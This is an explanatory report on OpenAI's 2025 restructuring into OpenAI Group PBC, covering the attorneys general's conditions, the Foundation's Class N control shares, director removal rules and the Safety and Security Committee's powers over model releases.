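# The attorney general conditions on OpenAI's restructuring and future changes of control

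## Why two attorneys general had a say over OpenAI

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco business that develops ChatGPT. The charity was founded in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business has operated under the charity since 2019, at first through an unusual kind of company that limited what investors could earn. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned that company into a more conventional one, OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary shares for investors, employees and the charity. OpenAI calls this exchange of old interests for new shares the recapitalization.

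Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, could challenge OpenAI's restructuring because there was a charity at the top of the company's structure. Attorneys general don't normally have a say in how a technology company arranges its shares. Jennings and Bonta each agreed not to challenge the restructuring, on conditions, some of which apply whenever someone later proposes to buy OpenAI Group or rewrite its charter.

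### A charity with a company beneath it

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the charity's first filing with California's registry of charities, includes a copy of its certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, the corporation exists only for charitable and educational purposes, and specifically to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes. No director, officer or other private person may profit from its income or assets. If it closes, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use.

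The certificate also bars OpenAI, Inc. from issuing stock, so it had no stockholders, who in an ordinary company elect the directors and stand to lose money if the directors do badly. Under its first bylaws, the sitting directors were the only members, so they elected the directors themselves.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its purpose since 2015. It now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The phrase about humanity has legal weight because it is in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which fix what the charity may do with its property. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, quotes the phrase from the articles in *An Open Letter*, its appeal to the two attorneys general.

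By 2018 the directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the work. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to Bonta from the charity's lawyers, blamed the cost of computing power. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. So in 2019 the board created a "capped-profit" company. Investors, including Microsoft, put money into the company rather than the charity. Their returns were limited, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the charity. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the value of the original holding. The charity's board controlled the company throughout, and OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

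When the charity set up this company, it gave it some of its own assets. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the charity received in return a capped stake, at a value set by an independent appraiser, on top of its claim to everything above the caps. Those interests became nearly all it had. The lawyers told Bonta that the charitable assets consisted "principally" of equity in the capped-profit company. In its tax return for 2024, the OpenAI Foundation (the same legal entity as OpenAI, Inc.) reported gross receipts of only $691,271, while OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion the following year. A plan to rearrange the company's ownership was therefore a plan to exchange almost everything the charity owned, which is the kind of transaction charity law is meant to regulate.

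### Charity law and the attorney general

Once someone gives money to a charity, they no longer own it. The charity's directors manage the money but don't own it either, and they must use it for the purpose stated in the founding documents. The intended beneficiaries are the public, or some part of it, and they are usually too numerous and scattered to monitor the directors, so state law gives that job to the attorney general.

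In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations. Attorney General Jennings had a say over OpenAI because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. Its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her department says she had three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of the new company's financial interests, to keep the charity in control of that company, and to get the charity fair treatment in the exchange, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

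California's claim rests on where the charity works and keeps its assets. OpenAI's 2017 registration form lists a Mountain View address for all four of its directors and officers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. OpenAI registered late. Charities must register within thirty days of first receiving assets, which OpenAI said it did on 7 January 2016, but the registry stamped its form on 28 August 2017. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, the parties recite that the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. The Act covers "foreign" nonprofits, those from outside California, if they do business or hold assets in the state. The parties name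 OpenAI's nonprofit as one of these and later confirm that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

The phrase "public benefit corporation" in that recital is easy to misread because it has two meanings, and the MOU uses both, a paragraph apart. In California's statutes, it means a type of charity. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, used it in that sense when it quoted the state's Government Code on the attorney general's primary responsibility for protecting such corporations' assets. In Delaware, it means a type of for-profit company, such as OpenAI Group.

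How far California's authority over a Delaware charity extends was an open question in 2025 and largely still is. That April, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The petition touched on which state's law should apply and on the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a corporation's home state governs how it runs itself. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue either point, saying the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. The MOU doesn't settle the question directly either. It describes the directors' duties to the charity as duties under Delaware law and bases California's interest on the charity's assets. But OpenAI did sign a document that treats the charity as subject to the California Act, which makes it awkward for the company to argue otherwise later.

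Delaware's review ended in a Statement of No Objection, in which the attorney general alone declared that she would not oppose the recapitalization, given a list of commitments from OpenAI. California's review ended in an MOU, a signed agreement between Bonta, acting for the people of the state, and OpenAI, Inc. In it, OpenAI makes a very similar list of commitments and Bonta agrees not to object.

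All of this authority is over the charity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits and have no comparable role over for-profit companies. Under charity law, they can influence the business only by holding the charity's directors to their duties in using the charity's powers over it. Without those powers, Jennings and Bonta would be supervising a very rich grant-maker with a large investment in an AI company, and would have little say over the AI company itself. The charity's control of the business therefore mattered to the two offices for their own sake as well as the charity's.

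### What a public benefit corporation must do

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit corporation that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. A benefit can be any positive effect, such as a scientific, medical or environmental one, on people or communities other than the stockholders as such. The directors must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. For OpenAI Group, the named benefit is the charity's own mission.

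The statute requires directors to balance three interests but leaves them a great deal of room in how they do it. A director who weighs the three meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". For example, if a board had to choose between releasing a lucrative product now and testing it for another six months, which might protect the public, either choice would comply on most facts. Directors also owe no duty that the people who stand to gain from the public benefit could enforce.

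That is weaker than the 2019 arrangement, under which the mission came before profit. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain made this their main objection in a follow-up letter in May 2025, after OpenAI had said that the charity would stay in control. They argued that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission unless the certificate included one. The attorneys general obtained part of what the letter asked for. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but the ordinary balancing duty still applies to everything else, such as pricing or lobbying.

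The charity's subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the charity received a new name and a new set of shares. The charity itself did not become a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with one.

### Money and control

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists who owned OpenAI Group when the recapitalization closed. The Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune valued at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

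The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to get more shares later at a set price. It will get shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after fifteen years, and the higher the price is above that mark, the more shares it will get. A tenfold rise would value the shares that existed at closing at about $5 trillion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the deal, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation would use its stake to pay for its philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical work on making society resilient to AI.

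It is hard to judge from outside whether this was a good trade for the charity. Its old stake was reportedly about 2%, but it also had the right to all profit above the caps, and that right could have been worth more than everything else put together if OpenAI does build AGI. The caps are now gone. Not For Private Gain observed in November 2025 that OpenAI had published neither their details nor the number of shares the warrant could yield, so nobody without the private figures could compare the two packages. The campaigners also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for very fast growth and might tempt its directors to favour speed where caution would be better for the public.

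The Foundation's 26% stake is ordinary equity, the same type that Microsoft and the employees hold, so its value rises and falls with theirs. The stake doesn't give the Foundation control. If the power to choose directors followed ownership, the other holders could outvote the Foundation by almost three to one, and Microsoft alone would have slightly more votes than the Foundation.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, a special class of shares that only the Foundation holds and that is separate from its ordinary stake. These shares carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, along with a set of vetoes. Under the MOU the Foundation keeps control "so long as" it holds the Class N stock, and the agreement sets no minimum for its ordinary stake. The Foundation could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for its grants, or see its 26% stake shrink as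 OpenAI Group issues new stock to investors, and still appoint every director. It could also give up the Class N stock and lose control of the company while keeping all its ordinary shares and their value on paper. The MOU leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's board.

The second possibility troubled the critics most. In their open letter, they argued that control over how AGI is developed and governed was so central to the charity's purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. This implies that a fair price would not cure the breach. An appraiser can tell an attorney general whether $130 billion is a reasonable figure for a block of shares, but it is much less clear what figure would compensate "all of humanity" for the right to decide who runs OpenAI. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have left the charity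 with a financial stake but without that right.

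## December 2024 to October 2025: from ending nonprofit control to two conditional approvals

### The plan of December 2024

Both attorneys general began asking about a restructuring before OpenAI announced one. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. On 6 December, Christopher Lamerdin, one of Bonta's deputies, wrote to ask how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the charity and what those assets were worth. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that he cited the clause in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicates its assets to charitable purposes. He asked for a reply by 8 January.

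On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2024). The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would swap its old interests for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

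OpenAI never explicitly wrote that the charity would lose control, but the plan is hard to read any other way. The Delaware Department of Justice later described it as a proposal to remove the charity from overseeing the for-profit business. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, complained that the company hadn't explained how it would divide the voting rights. He also worried that a well-funded but separate charity would leave the business too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

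OpenAI's case for the plan was mostly about money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and investors willing to back OpenAI on that scale wanted "conventional equity". OpenAI also objected that its board couldn't directly consider the interests of those who would finance the work, although the 2019 structure was meant to operate that way.

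In a funding round in October 2024, which valued the company at $157 billion, OpenAI promised investors that it would finish the conversion by late 2026, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*. A larger round in March 2025, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, had a tighter deadline. Fortune reported that OpenAI would get the full $40 billion only if it completed the restructuring by the end of 2025. These deadlines gave Jennings and Bonta a good deal of leverage, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars if it dragged on into 2026.

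### The Musk-led bid

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered about $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a rival company, xAI, and was already suing to stop the restructuring. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the buyers wanted to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research lab (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*). Altman rejected the offer the same day on X, Musk's social network, and offered to buy X for a tenth of Musk's bid.

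The buyers named a price of $97.375 billion, but the final price was open to negotiation. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025) described their four-page letter of intent, which OpenAI's lawyers had filed in court. The buyers expected to pay entirely in cash and wouldn't make the purchase depend on borrowing from outside lenders. They first wanted access to OpenAI's books, premises and staff. OpenAI had until 10 May to answer.

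Two days after the announcement, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its restructuring plan, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025). The charity's board formally rejected the bid on 14 February. "OpenAI is not for sale," said Bret Taylor, its chair, in a statement that Metz (2025) reported for Bloomberg. In the rejection letter, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes at length, OpenAI said the new court filing proved that the offer was "not a bid at all". It added that even the original offer was not in the best interests of the mission, and that the board's decision was unanimous.

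A charity's directors can refuse the highest bidder more easily than an ordinary company's directors can. Their duty is to the charity's mission, so they can reject a buyer who they think would damage it, whatever the price. Musk's bid still made trouble for OpenAI, because it put a public price on the charity's assets while the company was working out how much to give the charity for them. Altman had reportedly been considering about half that price. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would now find it hard to justify paying less than $97 billion.

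The charity eventually received shares worth about $130 billion, but that figure isn't directly comparable to Musk's offer, which was for control as well as everything else. Buyers normally pay extra for control, and in October 2024 Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, had estimated that this control premium was at least $30 billion for OpenAI. In the final deal the charity took shares and kept control, so nobody had to put a price on control.

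The week after the rejection, the Financial Times reported that Altman and the board were considering giving the charity special voting rights in the new company. They had made no firm decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025). Under the December plan, the charity would have held ordinary shares, so a hostile buyer who collected enough of the other shares could have outvoted it. Special voting rights would prevent that. Nolan noted that the charity's board could also use them to overrule other investors, and that they would help OpenAI answer the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

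This is close to what the Class N stock now does, and it was under discussion as a takeover defence about eight months before the attorneys general accepted it as a protection for the charity. It can serve both purposes. Companies often issue special voting rights to "entrench the power of founders", as the Financial Times put it in a passage that Not For Private Gain quoted to the attorneys general in May. A veto can stop careful buyers as well as reckless ones, and it keeps the current directors in place either way. In February 2025, the directors who would have held the new rights were the people Musk's group wanted to displace, including Altman, who was also chief executive of the business.

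Musk's group would not necessarily be a better guardian of the charity. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

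### The objectors' case

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that petitioned Bonta on 9 April, had more than 50 member organisations. The coalition valued the assets at stake at up to $300 billion, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. It argued in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that OpenAI had been breaking charity law for years and that the December plan would complete the process.

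The petitioners started from the rule that all assets of a charity operating in California are held for its charitable purposes. In 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit company. The petitioners accepted that this was technically lawful, but only because the charity's board clearly controlled the company. In their view, the board lost that control in November 2023, when it fired Altman and then had to take him back under pressure from people with a financial stake in the company. Directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The petitioners reasoned that a board that couldn't dismiss the chief executive couldn't protect the charity's assets either, and that the December plan would remove its remaining formal control.

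They also argued that the charity was violating its tax-exempt status because most of the benefit went to private investors. They said Microsoft's $10 billion investment entitled it to as much as 75% of profits until it had recovered its money, and to a 49% stake. The charity, they said, would get nothing for years and then no more than 2% of profits for the foreseeable future.

The petitioners asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. They had a precedent in the 1990s conversions of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals. After Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

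Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general eight days later and asked for nearly the opposite remedy. The signatories, who included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, wanted control to stay with the existing charity. In their April letter, Not For Private Gain listed six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt:

- Profit came second to the charitable purpose.
- The people in charge had a duty to pursue that purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce.
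- Investors' profits were capped.
- Most of the board was independent.
- AGI, once built, would belong to the charity.
- OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that most of these safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The campaigners asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles to the mission a year later. They also argued that a charity has no legal power to take a step that clearly threatens its purpose, even if disinterested directors approve it. They warned Jennings and Bonta that once the business was outside the charity's control, only stockholders, not the attorneys general, could sue its directors over the balance between profit and mission, and that stockholders would mostly sue for more profit.

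The disagreement over remedies was about whether the existing board could still do its job. The coalition thought November 2023 had shown that it could not. Not For Private Gain argued that the board's powers were worth saving if the attorneys general ensured it had the independence and information to use them. The coalition's remedy deals more directly with a captured board, but it would have put OpenAI under new owners chosen in a state enforcement action, a far bigger step for an attorney general than blocking a plan.

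### The reversal of 5 May

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business, which the attorneys general and both groups of objectors had attacked. OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control and also become a large shareholder in the new public benefit corporation. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings's department described those conversations with the attorneys general as "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

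OpenAI kept the rest of the December plan and confirmed that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with several competitors. Investors seem to have minded the caps more than the charity's control. Two days later, The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported Altman's statement that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion. That weakens the suggestion that OpenAI had to end the charity's control to raise the money.

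OpenAI didn't say how large the charity's stake would be or what "control" would involve. Bloomberg reported that the company had not yet decided whether the charity could fire the new company's directors. In a statement in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, the foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, renewed the coalition's demand for an independent public trust, "completely separate from any for-profit interests".

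Not For Private Gain called the change a possible step in the right direction. But in its letter of 12 May, it argued that the charity might be unable to protect the mission even if it could appoint and fire every director. If the new company's directors weighed profit against the mission in a hard case and chose profit, the charity could fire them. But their replacements, it said, would have the same legal duties and face the same facts, so they might have to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore wanted a mission-first clause in the company's certificate, along with either durable powers for the charity, including the power to fire executives, or some other independent way to enforce the directors' duty.

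On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their reply to the coalition's petition that the charity would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have consent rights over changes to the mission and over "any sale or other change-of-control transactions". This promise was much more definite than anything in the announcement ten days earlier, and most of it reappears in the October documents.

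The lawyers denied that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the charity's control. The denial was accurate by 15 May, but the coalition had written its petition in April, when the December plan was still OpenAI's stated position. They answered the charge that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets by saying that the charity still owned its equity in the business. On tax, they compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. They also conceded that many potential backers had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it.

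The lawyers' answer to the Musk bid matters most for later deals. They called the bid a sham, but also argued that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant to the value of the charity's assets, because "the recapitalization involves no change in control". They rejected the coalition's demand for a valuation based on a change in control for the same reason. This argument worked in 2025 because the charity was keeping control. If the Foundation ever agrees to give up control, the argument will no longer apply, and OpenAI would have a hard time explaining why the valuation should exclude the price of control.

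### The final review

Over the summer, Jennings had her outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis analyse the revised plan, while Bonta's office conducted what he later called extensive negotiations with OpenAI. Safety also became more urgent. On 5 September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that had each followed long use of ChatGPT. They told the company that it and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety.

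On 11 September OpenAI announced that the charity's stake would be worth about $100 billion. The next day, in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman asked both attorneys general to reject the plan and questioned whether $100 billion was enough. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to an estimated $500 billion in under two years, partly, he thought, because investors expected the profit caps to be removed. He argued that the charity should receive at least the difference between the company's value with the caps and without them. If the attorneys general approved the plan, he wanted the shares to go to independent charities.

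OpenAI gave Bonta formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. The MOU is dated 27 October, two weeks after the second notice, though Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and the recapitalization closed.

Neither office published a finding that the charity got a good price. Jennings's department gave no figures from Moelis's work when it announced the outcome. In the MOU, the California Attorney General's Office relied on information from OpenAI, including a statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, no material change in its business, and approval by the charity's board.

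Compared with the lawyers' letter in May, the October documents added detailed rules on safety decisions and a duty to notify the attorneys general before major changes. They also tied control to the Class N stock, although Altman had told employees in May that the charity's control of the business "will not change".

### How people reacted

Jennings said the outcome resulted from "a long and intensive negotiation" and stressed that safety and security would now come first. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stayed in California. He also promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. OpenAI described nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the two offices, The Philadelphia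 Inquirer (2025) reported. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of those talks, and that the company and the public were better off for them.

In November, Not For Private Gain gave the deal qualified approval, calling it a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The deal looks like a victory compared with the December plan, which would have given the charity no more say than any other minority stockholder. It looks less like one compared with the 2019 structure, in which the charity managed the business outright and was to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. The campaigners called the loss of this role over AGI "poignant", though they accepted that OpenAI could hardly have kept that promise and also sold shares to the public.

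The campaigners' main worry about control was that nearly the same people sat on both boards. At closing, only one of the charity's directors was not also a director of the company. The attorneys general required a second such director within a year. The campaigners wrote that if the directors who sit on both boards end up loyal mainly to the company, the charity's power to hire and fire them will be "effectively meaningless".

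Public Citizen thought the charity's control was already illusory. Weissman said the charity had been "little more than a rubber stamp" since Altman's return in 2023, and that giving it more shares would only make the business less accountable. Ordinary stockholders can put pressure on a company's directors, but OpenAI's directors would answer mainly to a charity that, in his view, followed their lead. He compared the arrangement to a dual-class share structure, which founders use to keep outside investors from overruling them. The October terms met neither of his requests, since the same charity kept both the shares and the votes.

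## October 2025: the shares and votes that keep the Foundation in control

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group by choosing its directors and through a committee of the Foundation's board that can intervene directly in safety decisions. Jennings and Bonta obtained nearly identical terms on both powers. Not For Private Gain matches paragraphs 2 to 5, 8 to 11 and 13 to 16 of the MOU to paragraphs 1 to 4, 6 to 9 and 11 to 14 of Delaware's Statement of No Objection. OpenAI also had to write some of the terms into OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of shares. Delaware approved the certificate on 28 October, the day the recapitalization closed, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

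### The right to appoint directors

Under paragraph 2 of the MOU that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Even an investor who bought every ordinary share could not appoint a director, whereas in most companies anyone who buys more than half of the voting shares can eventually choose the board.

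The Class N stock may consist of one share. The certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and a single Class N share would explain the final one. Bracy and Orson Aguilar, who both belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, also describe it as "a special share" in their opinion article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

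Under paragraph 5 of the MOU, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". They would breach those duties if they filled one of the seats with someone they expected to disregard the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene over such an appointment, or over a failure to remove a director who undermines the mission.

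OpenAI Group's mission must also be identical to the Foundation's, so the Foundation can judge the company's directors by its own goal. Under California's wording, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's existing mission would remain its mission "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the mission at the date of the deal but doesn't clearly rule out a later change. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in its summary that the mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", and gave no end date.

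### The right to remove them

The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the stockholders. The MOU uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint directors, and Delaware's summary makes the same distinction. Transformer, however, reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is accurate but leaves out the stockholders' power to remove them.

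Not For Private Gain says that power is in Article V of the certificate. The campaigners read the article to mean that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, but the other stockholders can't remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months.

The larger the Foundation's ordinary stake, the harder removal would be. The figures below assume that each ordinary share carries one vote, that removal takes two-thirds of all outstanding votes, and that the Foundation votes against it. At closing, the Foundation held 26% and everyone else held 74%, so the others would need about 90% of their votes (66.7 of 74 percentage points). In general, if the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the votes, the others need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of theirs.

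| Foundation's share of votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director | Support from others that the Foundation needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | about 90% | just over 7% of all votes |
| 20% | about 83% | just over 13% of all votes |
| 0% | about 67% | just over 33% of all votes |

The Foundation could block any removal by itself if it held more than a third of the votes, but its stake is more likely to shrink as OpenAI Group sells new shares, unless the warrant pays out. At the closing figures, Microsoft could prevent a removal that the Foundation opposed, because the employees and other investors have only 47% between them. Even with Microsoft's 27%, they would need about 84% of their own votes to reach the required two-thirds.

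These results depend on how the two-thirds is counted. If it applied only to votes cast, holders of 52% could outvote the Foundation's 26% if everyone else abstained, so they would need about 70% of the other holders' votes rather than 90%. With the Foundation at 20%, half of the other votes could be enough. The certificate also authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, and the results would change if some of them carried more or fewer votes than ordinary shares.

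OpenAI Group's board had seven directors at closing, so under the annual limit the other stockholders could remove only two in any twelve months. They would need just over a year to remove a majority of the board and just over three years to remove all seven. The Foundation would appoint every replacement, and the MOU does not prevent it from immediately reappointing a director who had been removed.

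So investors can't take over the company this way, but they can remove individual directors. Not For Private Gain warns that they would remove those they consider too focused on the mission. A director who knows this might be more reluctant to oppose a profitable plan, even if no vote takes place. The threat is weak at present, since the Foundation would need few allies to defeat a removal vote. It would become more serious if the Foundation sold most of its ordinary shares. The Foundation's own power to remove directors is much easier to use, because it needs only a vote of its board, while investors have to organise a vote of the stockholders.

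### The mission-only rule

Not For Private Gain objected that replacement directors might have to make the same choices as the people they replaced. The attorneys general addressed this objection in one area, "safety and security issues". On those issues, paragraph 8 of the MOU requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

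The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate and relies on Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets a company's certificate depart from the usual rules on how its board manages the business. When directors decide whether to release a lucrative model before its safety tests are complete, they can't count the profit as a benefit to stockholders, even though the ordinary balancing duty would let them. If they counted it anyway, the Foundation could replace them with people legally required to disregard it.

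It is hard to know which decisions the rule covers. Bracy and Aguilar complain that OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation don't define "safety and security decisions". The MOU partly defines the scope by extending the rule to everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. The committee may therefore be able to widen the rule's reach by taking up more subjects.

Whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is clearly a safety decision, and the price of a ChatGPT subscription normally isn't. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as how much computing power to give safety researchers, how a chatbot should talk to a distressed teenager and whether to oppose a proposed safety law. In a separate paragraph of the MOU, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but the paragraph doesn't specify whether the mission-only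 rule covers those risks. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

Directors who follow the rule can still consider money if they connect it to the mission. They might believe that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs the revenue from a new model to do so. The rule allows that argument, which often leads to the same decision as concern for the stockholders would. OpenAI encourages this thinking by describing its mission and commercial success as advancing together. Not For Private Gain also cites a March 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI wrote that it builds AI to help people solve hard problems because this benefits the most people. One could read that to mean that making useful tools is the main way to pursue the mission, in which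 case almost any popular product would serve it.

The campaigners therefore rely partly on paragraph 4, which requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. It contains the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, which makes sense only if the mission is to make sure AGI goes well, whoever builds it. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate, and Not For Private Gain accepts that it would have to be there to bind the company legally, so for now it is mainly useful as evidence of what the mission means.

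### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can also act on safety without replacing any directors, through its Safety and Security Committee. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, lists this "direct power over safety decisions" separately from the right to appoint and fire directors.

The committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk before releasing a model, and can halt the release altogether. It can do either even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, the limits the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

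The California Attorney General required a contract between OpenAI Group and the Foundation to make these powers binding on the company. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must promptly send the Attorney General's office the contract and any material amendments, and the Foundation must notify the office before making material changes to the committee's authority.

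The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of OpenAI Group. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive all the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives on AI safety and security. These rights help the committee learn about releases it may need to stop.

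The full extent of the committee's powers isn't public. Under the MOU, they come from a written consent that the charity's board adopted on 15 September 2024, but the MOU quotes only a short passage about "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but OpenAI hasn't published a full account of that practice. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to release the consent and any other documents describing the committee's responsibilities.

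Without those documents, it is hard to know what an "effective" approval right means. The company might need the committee's approval before each major release, or it might be free to go ahead unless the committee objects. If the committee did not decide in time, the first arrangement would delay the release and the second would allow it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) still said that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right.

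Even a clear veto takes work to use well. Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. It also asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each important safety decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

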